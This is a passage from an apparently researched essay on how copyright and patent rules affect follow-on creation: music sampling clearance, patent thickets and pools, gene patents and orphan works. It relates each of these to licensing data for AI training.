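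Whether the change was a loss is partly a matter of taste. McLeod and DiCola think licensing closed off a way of making music. Sewell considers the results for musicians neither simply good nor bad, because every group found ways to adapt. McLeish points out that the lawsuits did not kill hip-hop, which kept referring to older music through interpolation. But Hank Shocklee of the Bomb Squad thought interpolation was a poor replacement for sampling. Willey quotes his complaint that a guitar newly recorded in the studio lacks the compression of one taken from a record, and hits "more like a pillow than a piece of wood".

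### What clearance would have cost

McLeod and DiCola estimated what two of the most sample-heavy albums would have cost under later licensing practice. According to Willey's summary, Public Enemy would have lost $4.47 on every copy of *Fear of a Black Planet*, and the Beastie Boys $7.87 on every copy of *Paul's Boutique*. ACC Docket puts the total losses at about $5 million for the first album and, on 2.5 million copies, $20 million for the second. The engineer Mario Caldato Jr. recalled that the Beastie Boys spent a little over $250,000 on clearances for *Paul's Boutique*, or about 10 cents a copy.

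These estimates are for albums that nobody would have made on those terms, and they depend heavily on the fees owners would have asked for. They also assume the artists cleared every sample before release. Owners can ask for more once an album is finished, because the artist then has to pay or rework the song.

The cost of licensing samples climbed quickly as the usual terms changed. The law firm McPherson LLP, in *Pick Me Pick Me The New Copyright Lottery*, says that early clearances usually cost a single payment of $500 to $1,000. Publishers later expected a share of the new song, generally 15% to 50%, and labels expected an advance of $2,000 to $15,000 plus 2 to 7 cents per copy. If three publishers each wanted 40%, their claims would add up to more than the whole song. This problem, a form of royalty stacking, also occurs with patents. Danny Rubin, who clears samples for a living, told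 McLeod and DiCola that songs with two or more samples had become impractical to license.

The advance also costs small releases more per copy. An advance of $5,000 is $1 a copy for a record that sells 5,000 copies and half a cent for one that sells a million. Willey adds that independent artists rarely know the people at publishing companies who approve requests, so they wait longer and pay more. *The “Veto Power” of Fragments*, in the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, describes a three-year delay to an album by even a star like A$AP Rocky and says that many independent projects "simply die in an inbox".

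The complaints of independent artists seem to contradict Watson's finding that prominent artists cut back most. Both can be true if obscure artists kept sampling without permission and the licensing system shut them out only when they wanted a proper release. Watson measured how much people sampled, while the complaints are about what independent artists could legally sell.

### Did the ruling cause the change?

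Dense sampling began to decline before Judge Duffy's decision, so the decision alone can't explain its end. The average number of samples per song had peaked by 1990. The densest song in McLeish's 1991 group had 14 samples, down from 17 the year before, and almost all of the songs in that group came out before the ruling on 17 December.

Artists and labels may have been reacting to lawsuits before any court had decided one. EPMD had already paid off several artists, and Public Enemy's Chuck D says his group had to change its style by 1991 because defending against a claim cost too much. Anticipation like this complicates many natural experiments. If labels were already cutting back on samples, comparing the years before and after the December 1991 ruling understates the effect of the whole shift towards licensing, though it may still overstate the effect of the ruling itself.

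Fashion is the other explanation for the decline in sampling. Dr. Dre's album *The Chronic* came out in December 1992 and Snoop Doggy Dogg's *Doggystyle* in 1993, and their smooth, slow gangsta rap with synthesisers and live musicians soon spread through the genre. Producers who wanted that sound needed fewer samples whatever the law required. McLeish warns that the correlation does not prove the ruling caused the decline, though she is confident it played an important role.

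But the new sound was partly a response to licensing. Gangsta rap was as dense with samples as any other hip-hop in 1990, when N.W.A. put 17 of them in "100 Miles and Runnin'", which Dr. Dre co-produced. He later turned to interpolation because it gave him more control over each sound and avoided fees for recordings. A study that treated gangsta rap purely as a rival explanation would therefore attribute some of the law's effect to fashion.

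The pattern of the decline also suggests that cost was a cause. Songs without samples became rarer, whereas they should have become more common if producers had simply lost interest in sampling. The Beastie Boys, who did not make gangsta rap, used far fewer samples on their 1992 album, and their keyboard player had heard that an accountant told them they couldn't make money otherwise. His account is second-hand, but it fits the licence terms.

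Brandão Saúde's thesis is the main evidence against the view that the December 1991 ruling reduced sampling. It tested whether the trend in sampling broke at the ruling, using 16 Billboard charts from 1990 to 1993, four a year with 50 entries each. It found no clear causal effect on the number of samples or on the share that were re-performed. But the charts combined rap with R&B, so a change among a few sample-heavy rap groups would barely change the totals, and eight charts on each side of the ruling give little power to detect a modest break. The thesis is therefore better evidence against a sudden collapse in December 1991 than against a gradual effect of licensing.

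Licensing pressure probably explains most of the disappearance of songs very dense with samples and a smaller part of the fall in average density. The ruling probably sped up a change that was already under way. McLeish's corpus stops in 1993, so it doesn't cover the effects of the later *Bridgeport* ruling.

### Songs whose copyright ran out

The ruling affected every hip-hop producer at once, so hip-hop has no comparison group, but a study of older music does. *Copyright Protection and Cumulative Creation* (Didwania 2018) used a database of music sampling to follow how often later musicians reused songs from the early twentieth century. Copyright on these songs ended at known dates, so Didwania could compare how often musicians reused each song before and after its copyright ended, while allowing for years in which they reused more music of every kind.

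Songs in copyright got less than half the use they would have had in the public domain. An earlier version of Didwania's paper put the figure at roughly 25% to 50%. Didwania also tested false expiry dates two, five or ten years before or after the true one, and the results suggested that the effect began at the true date. Musical fashion is unlikely to change for each song just as its copyright ends, so this is stronger causal evidence than the hip-hop counts.

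The study measures use of particular songs, though, not total borrowing. A musician who picks a free song may be passing over a protected one, so some of the gap is a shift between songs, like the film makers' switch to older newsreels, and total borrowing falls by less than half. The songs were also decades old, and the result may not hold for recent hits, whose owners may be easier to find.

### What the original artists gained

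Owners who refuse to license a sample may be giving up sales of the original song. Schuster, Mitchell and Brown (2019), in *Sampling Increases Music Sales*, examined sales of older songs sampled in hits on Billboard's year-end charts for 2006 to 2015. Sales rose after the sampling, and the increase was statistically significant at the 99.99% level. It was larger when the sample included lyrics or ran throughout the new song. Schuster and colleagues argue that courts should presume, within limits, that sampling is fair use, since it seems to benefit the market for the original.

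The increase is highly significant, so it is unlikely to be chance, but significance does not measure its size. The study also covers only songs that were sampled in big hits, which get the most publicity, and being sampled in an obscure record may do nothing for the original. The finding does support an older claim by George Clinton, whose out-of-print albums came back into circulation after younger artists sampled them, according to Willey.

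Higher payments won't persuade every artist to allow a sample. Brandão Saúde notes that artists who turn requests down, O'Sullivan among them, most often worry that the new song will spoil the meaning of the old one.

### What carries over to AI training

Substitution is the result most likely to carry over to AI training. When sampling recordings became expensive, producers re-performed the music instead, which required one licence rather than two. AI developers who lose access to some text will also look for material that does a similar job with fewer permissions, such as public-domain books or synthetic text. Experiments on restricted corpora can test how well these substitutes work, and Shocklee's complaint is a reason not to assume that they match the original.

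Licensing would probably also push developers towards fewer and larger sources. Each deal takes time and money however much material it covers, which is why producers kept long loops and dropped the short bursts. By the same logic, a developer would sign contracts with news groups and academic publishers that own millions of pages, and leave out personal sites and small forums. If the analogy holds, models would learn from a narrower range of work. Watson's finding on the diversity of sampled music is the closest measured result, and extending it from songs to training corpora is an inference.

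A training corpus is much more like *Paul's Boutique* than the average hip-hop song, because it borrows from a great many works that each contribute little. Albums of that kind largely vanished from the charts after courts required licences, while a pop-rap single with two samples needed only a handful of agreements and changed little. A rule that requires a separate licence for each work would therefore probably affect AI training more than the modest fall in the average sample count suggests. A statutory or collective licence, which musicians never got for samples, would avoid most of this problem.

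Hip-hop is a poor guide to how well training licences could be enforced, because a sample is audible and a training document usually leaves no such trace. Software can now find even short samples, but an author who wants to show that a document was used for training needs the developer's records, and a lawsuit or a disclosure law may be the only way to get them. Producers who wanted to avoid paying had to distort a sample until nobody could recognise it. A developer can avoid detection just by keeping its corpus secret, so a licence rule for training would mainly bind companies that disclose their data or end up in court.

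The advertising effect that Schuster and colleagues measured also depends on the sample being audible. A listener who hears an old chorus in a new song may buy the original, but someone who reads a chatbot's answer usually doesn't know which documents the model learned from. Authors therefore can't expect training to bring them readers the way sampling brought Clinton new listeners.

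## Do many overlapping patents block the work that builds on them?

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually until 20 years after the application. Unlike copyright, it applies even to people who came up with the same idea independently, so a company can infringe patents it has never heard of. Songs with two or more samples were already hard to license, and an electronics maker can need hundreds of licences. More than 246 US patents, held by 24 owners, cover MPEG-4 Visual, a common standard for compressing video.

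Economists have better evidence on patents than on samples, partly because patent applicants must cite relevant earlier inventions, which leaves a record of follow-on work. Patents seem to block much of that work in some industries and very little in others.

### Too many owners

In the early 1990s the law professor Michael Heller noticed that many shops in Moscow stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. Several agencies and organisations had rights over each shop, and any of them could veto its use. Heller called this the tragedy of the anticommons, in which a resource goes to waste because too many people can keep others out. The name reverses the better-known tragedy of the commons, in which people overfish a fishing ground because nobody can restrict access to it.

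Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg warned in *Can Patents Deter Innovation?* (1998) that biomedical research could develop the same problem. Universities and companies were patenting early discoveries, and a firm developing a drug might need licences for many of them. Heller and Eisenberg also worried about reach-through licences, which give the owner of a research tool a share of whatever its user later discovers. In 2004, an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, still described the extent of the problem in intellectual property as "highly disputed".

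Shapiro (2001), in *Navigating the Patent Thicket*, saw the same danger in semiconductors, software and e-commerce. A patent thicket is a set of overlapping patents that requires a company to get licenses from several owners before it can sell a new product. The US patent office granted nearly 5,000 patents relating to microprocessors in 1998.

### How royalties stack up

The economics of patent thickets goes back to 1838, when Antoine Augustin Cournot considered a brass maker who had to buy copper from one monopolist and zinc from another. He showed that brass would cost more, and the two monopolists would together earn less, than if a single firm sold both metals.

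A simple example shows why. Suppose a product sells Q = 1 − P units at price P, so everybody buys it when it is free and nobody buys it at a price of 1. It costs nothing to make, and competition between manufacturers keeps its price equal to the royalties they pay. Making it requires patents from n different owners.

An owner who charges a royalty of p earns p × Q. Raising the royalty slightly brings in a little more on each of the Q units still sold but loses p on every sale that disappears. The two effects balance when p = Q, or equivalently p = 1 − P. Since every owner reasons this way, they all charge the same royalty, and the price is P = np. Substituting gives p = 1 − np, so each owner charges 1/(n + 1).

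| Owners | Royalty each | Price of the product | Units sold | Owners' combined revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Output is 0.5 with one patent owner and 0.1 with nine. The nine owners together also earn only about a third of what a single owner would. Each charges too much because it ignores the royalties the other eight lose when its higher rate reduces sales.

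Shapiro proves a more general version. With N owners, the markup as a share of the price is N divided by the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers react to a price change. For a monopolist, it is 1 divided by the elasticity. In the example, the price rises only from 0.5 to 0.9, not ninefold, because buyers become more sensitive as the price climbs.

All of this assumes that every patent is essential. If the manufacturer could instead design around any of the nine patents at a cost of 0.02 per unit, no owner could charge more than 0.02, the royalties would total at most 0.18, and output would be at least 0.82. If any one of the nine patents were enough on its own, the owners would undercut one another until the royalty was close to zero. The number of owners is the same in all three cases, so one can't infer much about blocking from it without also knowing whether the owners'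 rights can replace one another. Shapiro says in a note that the thicket is "far less of a problem" for a manufacturer with several possible designs.

A replaceable patent can become essential if the patent office grants it after production has started. A manufacturer that knows about a patent in advance may be able to avoid it cheaply. Once the factory is running, redesigning the product is expensive, and the patent's owner can threaten to stop production and demand far more than the invention is worth. Shapiro calls this hold-up and doubts that private companies can do much about it without patent reform.

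### How a single owner can block a project

*Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015) sets out a model in which a single patent owner can block follow-on work without a thicket. Suppose a follow-on invention is equally likely to earn its developer 10 or 2 after development costs, and only the developer knows which. If the owner asks for a fee of 2, the developer always accepts. If the owner asks for 10, the developer accepts half the time, so the owner earns 5 on average. The owner therefore asks for 10, and the half of projects worth only 2 are dropped, even though a fee below 2 would have left both sides better off.

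If the patent owner and the follow-on developer both knew the value of the project, they would agree on a fee and the patent wouldn't block the work. Patents can even help when two firms might each hold back for fear that the other will finish first, because the patent owner can choose to license just one. Galasso and Schankerman conclude that theory alone can't settle whether patents reduce follow-on work.

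### What happens when a court strikes down a patent

Researchers can test for blocking by counting how often later inventors cite a patent before and after a court invalidates it, which is possible because applicants must go on citing relevant patents even after they become invalid. But a simple comparison of invalidated patents with surviving ones will hide any blocking, because owners of valuable technology fight harder to keep their patents and other inventors cite valuable technology more. In Galasso and Schankerman's data, this comparison shows no significant difference.

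Galasso and Schankerman estimated the effect of invalidating a patent by using the random assignment of judges at the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears all US patent appeals. A computer picks three judges for each case, and the judges differ greatly. One voted to invalidate patents in 24.4% of cases and another in 76.2%. Some patents were therefore invalidated because of the panel they happened to get, which had nothing to do with how useful the invention was. The study covered 1,357 decisions from 1983 to 2008.

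Invalidating a patent raised citations to it by other inventors by about 50% over the following five years. The estimate is imprecise, and its standard error implies a range of about 3% to 120%. Two other results make a causal explanation more plausible. The increase began only after two years, about as long as new research might take, whereas publicity from the case would have had an immediate effect. Invalidation also made no difference to citations of patents more than 15 years old, which were about to expire anyway.

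The effect varied widely between industries. Galasso and Schankerman's estimates imply that invalidation raised citations by 320% in medical instruments and biotechnology, 203% in electronics and 178% in computers and communications. They found no significant effect in drugs, chemicals or mechanical inventions. Products in the three affected fields combine many patented parts, and the effect was also larger in fields where the biggest owners held a small share of the patents. Heller, Eisenberg and Shapiro would predict this pattern. However, the estimates for individual fields come from a model based on those two characteristics, and when Galasso and Schankerman analysed electronics separately, they found no significant effect.

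Citations are an imperfect measure of innovation, so they also checked two fields in which companies must register new products or trials. Applications to sell related medical devices rose after a patent was invalidated, but clinical trials of related drugs did not.

These increases are too large for stacked royalties to explain. In the example above, removing one of nine owners raises output only from 0.1 to 0.11, and removing a sole owner only doubles it. Citations aren't the same as output, and real demand may not be linear, but an increase of 200% or 300% suggests that many followers had no licence, either because they could not agree on terms or because they never asked.

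The results by firm size support this reading. When courts struck down a patent owned by a large firm (one with more than 102 patents in the previous five years), citations from small firms with a handful of patents rose by about 520%. Galasso and Schankerman found no significant effect for any other combination of owner size and citing firm size. Most of the increase came from more small firms citing the patent. Their number rose by 285%, while citations per firm rose much less, and that rise was only marginally significant. Large companies often settle disputes by cross-licensing, in which each lets the other use its patents, but small firms have little to offer in return.

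Some of the increase in citations came from inventors who switched from similar patents to the newly free one. Citations to the closest substitutes fell by about 15.5%, which Galasso and Schankerman calculate would explain about a fifth of the effect. The sample consists of patents valuable enough to litigate in an appeals court, so the effect on an ordinary patent is probably smaller. The study measures the effect of removing one patent after the invention already exists, so it doesn't measure how many inventions would never have been made without the prospect of a patent.

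### Two studies of genes

Heidi Williams has worked on two studies of the human genome that seem to contradict each other. The first is about Celera, a company that raced the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence human DNA. The public project released its results within 24 hours. Celera published a draft in 2001 but protected its data by contract until the public project had sequenced the same genes, which it finished in 2003. Academics could use Celera's data for free in non-commercial research, but nobody could redistribute them, and companies had to negotiate a licence to sell products based on a Celera gene. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access.

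Celera held 1,682 genes in this way, about 6% of those known. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) compared them with genes that the public project sequenced in the same year.

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific publications per gene since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Share of genes used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

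The table exaggerates the effect of Celera's contracts, because the public project had deliberately targeted medically important genes first, leaving Celera with less promising ones. Williams therefore also followed the same genes over time and found that publications increased once a gene entered the public domain. She then compared Celera genes that became free in 2002 with those that became free in 2003. Both groups had attracted similar research beforehand, so the year a gene became free was close to random. Once free, the genes with an extra year of protection attracted as many new papers as the others, but knowledge of their links to diseases and other traits never caught up. Overall, Williams estimates that Celera's protection reduced research and product development by 20% to 30%.

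This is a strong result because the restriction was mild. It lasted two years at most, academics were largely exempt, and everybody knew the data would soon be free. But Williams doesn't claim the world would have been better off without Celera. The public project sped up after Celera began competing with it, and earlier sequencing may have been worth more than the lost research.

The second study, *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation* (Sampat and Williams, 2019), found that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on follow-on research or commercial investment. Sampat and Williams matched the gene sequences in patent applications with later work on the same genes. One test compared genes whose applications succeeded with genes whose applications failed. Another used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, much as Galasso and Schankerman did with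 judges.

Both results can be right because the two kinds of protection work differently. Celera required companies to sign a contract before using its data and barred them from passing the data on. A patent applicant has to publish the invention, so anyone can read a patented gene sequence. A laboratory that uses the sequence without permission risks a lawsuit only if the owner notices and cares. Sampat and Williams's result is also an average, so it could hide a few patents that blocked a great deal of work. The difference between controlling access and owning a right is probably the main explanation, though neither study tests it directly.

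### Do researchers notice patents?

Interviews and surveys support this explanation. For a chapter in *Patents in the Knowledge-Based Economy* (2003), John Walsh, Ashish Arora and Wesley Cohen conducted 70 interviews about patents on research tools with people at universities and at biotechnology and drug companies. Hardly anybody could name a worthwhile project that patents had stopped. People bought licences, invented around the patent, challenged it in court or quietly infringed it.

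Walsh, Charlene Cho and Cohen followed this up with *View from the Bench* (2005), a survey of academic biomedical researchers. Only about 1% said that somebody else's patent had delayed a project by more than a month, and none had abandoned a project because of one. Few of them checked for patents, but they couldn't run experiments without physical materials such as cell lines. They had much more trouble getting these from other laboratories, which refused roughly a fifth of requests.

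Surveys like these may miss some blocking, since people don't report projects they never thought of or companies they never founded. Academics are also poor targets for lawsuits because they have little money and sell nothing. The surveys are therefore consistent with Galasso and Schankerman's finding that patents deter small firms, which sell things and can't easily afford a trial.

Patents may also keep firms out of a market altogether. Iain Cockburn and Megan MacGarvie, in *Entry and Patenting in the Software Industry* (2011), studied 27 narrow software markets from 1990 to 2004. A 10% increase in the number of patents relevant to a market was associated with a 3% to 8% fall in the rate of entry, and the relationship grew stronger after courts made software easier to patent in the mid-1990s. Firms that held relevant patents of their own were more likely to enter. The study controlled for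 demand and market structure, but patents were not randomly assigned and may pile up in markets that are hard to enter for other reasons. Its result points in the same direction as Galasso and Schankerman's but deserves less weight.

### Patent pools

Owners can avoid stacked royalties by forming a patent pool, which licenses all of their patents as a package for a single fee. In the example with nine owners, a pool would charge 0.5 instead of a total of 0.9. Output would rise from 0.1 to 0.5, and the owners' combined revenue from 0.09 to 0.25. Although buyers and owners both gain, pools may not form without help, because somebody has to organise them and competition authorities are suspicious of rivals who set prices together. Governments sometimes intervene. Shapiro describes how the US aircraft industry pooled its patents in 1917 after pressure from Franklin D. Roosevelt, then Assistant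 Secretary of the Navy.

The historical record of patent pools is less encouraging than the theory. Ryan Lampe and Petra Moser studied the first American pool, which the leading sewing machine companies formed in 1856 to end their lawsuits. In *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?* (2010), they found that members patented less while the pool existed. Patents are only a proxy for progress, so they also tracked how many stitches a minute the machines could sew. Improvements in speed slowed after the pool formed and resumed only after it dissolved in 1877. In a later paper, they found that inventors outside the pool had turned to an inferior type of stitch that the pool's patents didn't cover.

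Lampe and Moser later examined a larger sample of 20 industries that formed patent pools in the 1930s, when the US government relaxed its competition rules. Patenting fell by about 14% for each additional patent that a pool included, mainly in fields where the pool combined competing technologies. This fits Shapiro's advice that competition authorities should welcome packages of patents that a product needs together and distrust packages of patents that could replace one another. Pooling interchangeable patents ends price competition between the pool's members, and there are no stacked royalties for the pool to remove.

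### Are training documents like patents?

Royalties stack up when a product needs every right, but almost no single training document is essential. Developers already discard most of the pages they collect, so they would leave out an ordinary page if its owner demanded a high price. Under a rule that required licences, owners of ordinary text would therefore compete with one another, and the fee for each page would probably be very low. The form of the anticommons argument that the table of royalties illustrates mostly fails for general web text.

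Clearing rights costs money even if the fees are close to zero. If finding each owner and getting an answer cost just $1 a document, clearing the 3.15 billion web documents in the *Olmo 3* mix would cost more than $3 billion before any author was paid. Patent holders, by contrast, are listed in a public register, and a crowded field has thousands of them, not millions. Web text could therefore go unused, as the Moscow shops did, because too many people have to agree, even though no individual author has much bargaining power.

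Substitution also depends on other text being available. Developers can use other websites if one withdraws, but if a new law required licences for everything at once, the remaining free text would be mostly old books and whatever people chose to give away. Authors would still compete with each other on price, but developers could no longer avoid the clearance costs by switching to another site.

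Specialist fields are the main exception. A few publishers own much of the best medical and legal writing, so a developer who wants a model to work well in such a field may have no good replacement. Experiments that remove medical publishers from a corpus measure how much this matters. When one company owns a whole field, royalties can't stack, but the company can charge a monopoly price, misjudge what the developer can afford, or refuse to deal with a competitor. Thomson Reuters refused when the start-up ROSS asked to license Westlaw's content. Galasso and Schankerman also found blocking where the owner was large and the follower small.

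Hold-up is a risk even for ordinary text once a model exists. Before training, a developer can easily drop any document. Afterwards, it can't reliably remove a single work's influence without retraining, so the owner's bargaining power depends on what a court might order rather than on the text's value. Anthropic paid far more per book in its settlement than a copy would have cost, although the settlement concerned pirated files and not training itself. Rules that apply only to future models should therefore mainly lead developers to use other text, while a ruling that past training was unlawful would give considerable bargaining power even to owners of replaceable text.

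Many rightsholders favour collective licences, which would greatly reduce clearance costs. But most texts can substitute for one another, so a body that licensed them all would resemble the patent pools that Shapiro, and Lampe and Moser, give reasons to distrust. It would replace competing sellers with a single one, which would probably raise the price. Authors might want a higher price, and a public authority could limit it by setting the fee. A forecast of how collective licensing would affect AI development therefore has to specify who sets the price.

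## What happens to works whose owners cannot be found?

Royalties and patent pools depend on an owner who can collect the money. Orphan works, which include millions of old books, letters, photographs and newspapers, are still in copyright, but nobody can find their owners. Where the law requires permission, an owner who never answers blocks reuse as much as one who refuses. The Congressional Research Service's *“Orphan Works” in Copyright Law* notes that people avoid using many works that their owners have abandoned, because an owner could still turn up and sue.

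### How works lose their owners

Copyright lasts long enough for most people to lose track of it. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment on the Cross-Border Online Access to Orphan Works* (2011) gives the example of an author who writes a book at 25 and dies at 75, and whose book stays in copyright for 120 years. In that time the publisher may merge or close, and the author's heirs may not know that they own anything. Old contracts rarely mention online use, so even a library that knows who published a book may not know whether the publisher or the author's family holds the online rights. A book may also contain a poem or photograph with a different owner who cannot be found.

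No public record tracks these changes, because the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, forbids countries from making copyright depend on registration. Registers help in music, where most songwriters belong to collecting societies that need good records to pay them. The French society SACEM had never come across a composition missing from its database. Photographs often circulate without a name attached, and by some estimates as many as 90% of those in collections are orphan works.

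Works can become orphans for reasons other than age. Stratton (2011), in *Seeking New Landscapes*, tried to clear the rights in 140 books picked at random by computer from the British Library's catalogue, ten from each decade since 1870. Among the books that were definitely in copyright, the 1980s had the highest share of orphans, at 50%, though that is only a handful of books. Self-published works made up 51% of all the orphans.

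### Where the best-known figures come from

Three figures dominate the European debate: 13% of books in copyright are orphans, 95% of early newspapers are orphans, and clearing rights costs 20 to 50 times as much as scanning. All three come from Vuopala's *Assessment of the Orphan works issue and Costs for Rights Clearance* (2010), a study for the European Commission. Vuopala asked 17 representatives of cultural institutions for information, circulated the request on library mailing lists, and received 22 responses. She cautions that the study is not a comprehensive analysis.

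The 13% was based on estimates rather than searches for owners. According to the Berkeley Digital Library Copyright Project (2013), Oxford's Bodleian Library supplied estimates of how many British books from 1850 to 2009 had authors who were alive, had died less than 70 years ago, or had died earlier. Vuopala's study then applied the British rate to the whole EU and arrived at about 3 million orphan books.

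The 95% figure comes from a project that covered just over 60 British newspaper titles from before 1912. Staff and outside agencies spent 235 hours on them and identified the owners of almost 40 titles, but managed to contact only one. This is good evidence that clearing the rights to old newspapers is hard, but we can infer little from it about newspapers in other countries or later decades.

The University of Innsbruck's library guessed that finding a dissertation's author would cost 20 to 50 times as much as scanning the dissertation. It had scanned 216,000 German-language dissertations for €150,000, or about €0.70 each, and never looked for the authors because it expected the cost to be out of proportion. Its guess implies a modest €14 to €35 per search. Cornell University spent more than $50,000 of staff time on 343 books, about $146 each, and still couldn't determine who owned 58% of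 them. Carnegie Mellon University put the cost of a search at roughly $200 a title. The European Commission cites an estimate that Google scanned books for less than $10 each, so the library's guess seems about right for books, with a search costing at least 20 times as much as a scan.

Stratton's figures are a better guide to the share of orphans because they come from a random sample and real searches. Of the books that were or might have been in copyright, 43% were orphans, more than three times the Bodleian's rate. That group contained only about 100 books, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to a half. The sample also gives old books more weight than they have on the shelves, since publishers now produce far more titles.

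The owners of unpublished papers are even harder to find. Researchers spent more than 450 hours on 8,400 documents from the papers of Thomas E. Watson, a politician from the US state of Georgia. They identified about 3,300 authors but found dependable contact details for only two, one of whom was the newspaper magnate William Randolph Hearst. Together, those two had written four letters.

### Books that disappear while in copyright

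Even a known owner may not bother to keep a book available. Heald (2014), in *How Copyright Keeps Works Disappeared*, drew a random sample of 2,266 fiction titles that Amazon itself was selling new. An earlier report of the research, Fortune's *Copyright actually keeps many books off the market, study says* (2013), describes a steep drop in the number of titles at 1923, then the dividing line between books in the American public domain and those still in copyright. Amazon offered far more titles from the 1850s than from the 1950s.

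Heald also allowed for the growth of publishing by counting the titles from each decade in WorldCat, a catalogue that covers 72,000 libraries. *The Hole in Our Collective Memory* reports that publishers issued about eight times as many books in the 1980s as in the 1880s, yet Amazon stocked roughly equal numbers from the two decades. If age alone pushed books out of print, Amazon should have stocked fewer from the 1880s.

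Stratton found the same gap in a British sample of 140 books, of which 21% were still in print. Almost half of the books in print were copyrighted titles published since 1990, and most of the rest were public-domain books from around 1900. Didwania similarly found that musicians reused old songs much more once copyright ended.

Heald's numbers don't separate books with missing owners from books whose owners see no profit in a reprint. The distinction matters a great deal for AI training, because a company can offer money to an owner who has lost interest. Being out of print is also a smaller problem for a developer than for a reader, because a developer can buy a used copy and scan it, which Judge Alsup held to be fair use in the Anthropic case. Under a strict licensing rule, however, the developer would still have to find the owner.

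### What governments tried

Most countries that have addressed the problem let people use an orphan work after a "diligent search" for its owner. The EU's Orphan Works Directive of 2012 allows libraries, museums, archives and public broadcasters to digitise orphan works and put them online after searching for the owner and recording the result in a central database. A work that counts as an orphan in one member state then counts as one in all the others. Owners who reappear can end the work's orphan status and claim compensation. The directive excludes photographs that are not part of a published work, and private companies can't rely on it.

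Institutions hardly used the directive. The European Commission's *Report on the application of the "Orphan Works Directive" 2012/28/EU* (2022) counted 7,597 works and 122 active users in the orphan works database in October 2022. Even if all of those works were books, they would be about 0.25% of the 3 million orphan books in Vuopala's study. In June 2020, before Brexit removed the British entries, the database held 18,649 works, 61% of them from British organisations.

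Almost all of that British share probably came from one magazine. Korn, Kheria and Terras (2026), in *Orphan Works, Mass-Digitisation of Cultural Heritage, and Licensing Barriers*, report that the British Library used the directive to publish about 11,400 orphan works from *Spare Rib*, a feminist magazine that ran from 1972 to 1993 and had more than 4,500 contributors. The British share, 61 per cent of 18,649, is also about 11,400 works. When the exception lapsed in Britain at the end of 2020, the library took the archive offline.

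Libraries blamed the requirement to search for owners. Germany lists 229 sources to consult, and some countries require searchers to check every source on their list. Yet in a survey for the European Commission, 85% of the 40 respondents said that owners never or only rarely came forward to end a work's orphan status. This may be because the searches are thorough, or because owners do not know that a library is using their work. The European Commission says that many institutions also lack the money and staff for large digitisation projects, so a lighter search requirement would not have solved the whole problem.

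Britain added a licensing scheme in 2014. Anyone can apply, for any kind of work and for commercial use, but a licence lasts at most seven years and covers only the UK. Korn and colleagues count 1,832 works in the scheme's first ten years, out of an officially estimated 91 million or so orphans in British collections. The fees came to £53,744, or about £29 a work. A non-commercial licence costs 10 pence plus an administrative charge of £2.67 to £20, so price alone can't explain the low numbers. Searching for an owner can take a museum or library up to half a day per item. Canada, which has offered licences for much longer, issued 243 between 1990 and 2009 and only 40 between 2020 and 2025.

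The US Copyright Office proposed in 2006 to limit what copyright owners could claim from anyone who had used their work after a diligent search failed to find them. Congress considered bills to do this in 2006 and 2008 but passed neither. In a second report, summarised in Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Report by the US Copyright Office on orphan works and mass digitization* (2015), the Office treated mass digitisation as a different problem. Someone who wants to reuse one photograph lacks information about its owner, while a library that wants to scan a million books mainly lacks an efficient way to buy permission, even from owners it could find. The Office suggested a trial of extended collective licensing for such projects, but Congress has not adopted it.

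### Remedies that skip the search

The proposed Google Books settlement would have cleared far more works than any of these schemes. Google had been scanning library collections without permission, and authors and publishers sued in 2005. By the time they reached a deal in 2008, Google had scanned millions of books. The deal would have let Google display out-of-print books online in the United States unless the owners objected. A new registry would have looked for missing owners and distributed their share of the money. The European Commission worried that the deal would give American researchers a vast searchable library that Europeans lacked, and this was a main reason it proposed the Orphan Works Directive.

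Judge Denny Chin rejected the settlement in March 2011. He objected that it would give Google a considerable advantage over competitors and reward it for copying without permission. He also thought that Congress, not private parties, should decide what happens to orphan works. American courts later held that it was fair use for Google to scan books so that people could search them and see only short snippets. Google kept its search index, but readers did not get full access to the books.

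In the Nordic countries, extended collective licensing laws let a collecting society's agreement cover authors who are not members, unless they withdraw. Norway's National Library has used such an agreement to give people in Norway online access to about 250,000 books without searching for each owner.

| Remedy | Who can use it | Search for each owner? | Works covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU exception | Libraries, museums, archives, public broadcasters | Yes | 18,649 in June 2020; 7,597 in October 2022 |
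| UK licence | Anyone | Yes | 1,832 by December 2024 |
| US limit on claims | Anyone, as proposed | Yes | None; never enacted |
| Google Books settlement | Google | No | None; the court rejected it |
| Norwegian collective licence | National Library | No | About 250,000 books |

These projects differ in budget and purpose as well as in law, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the law. But the gap between Norway and the schemes that require a search for the owner is very large, and the libraries named that search as the main obstacle.

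The Berkeley Digital Library Copyright Project argued against collective licensing for orphan works because the collecting society would still have to search for owners to pay them. The society would also have a conflict of interest if it could keep money it failed to distribute. Stratton adds that collecting societies mostly represent people who publish commercially, so they rarely represent people who wrote letters and diaries.

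### What it would cost to clear a million books

As an illustration based on figures from two small studies, suppose a developer wanted to license one million books that may be in copyright and searched for each owner separately. At Carnegie Mellon's rough cost of $200 a title, the searches would cost $200 million, before any fees to authors. At Stratton's average of four hours a book, they would take 2,000 people a full year.

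In Stratton's study, owners gave permission for 17% of the books for which it was sought. Permission was not granted for 26%, nobody replied about another 26%, and there were no contact details for the remaining 31%.

| If permission came from | Books licensed | Search cost per licensed book |
|---|---|---|
| The same share of owners as in Stratton's study | 170,000 | About $1,180 |
| Every owner who answered | 430,000 | About $465 |
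| Every owner with contact details | 690,000 | About $290 |

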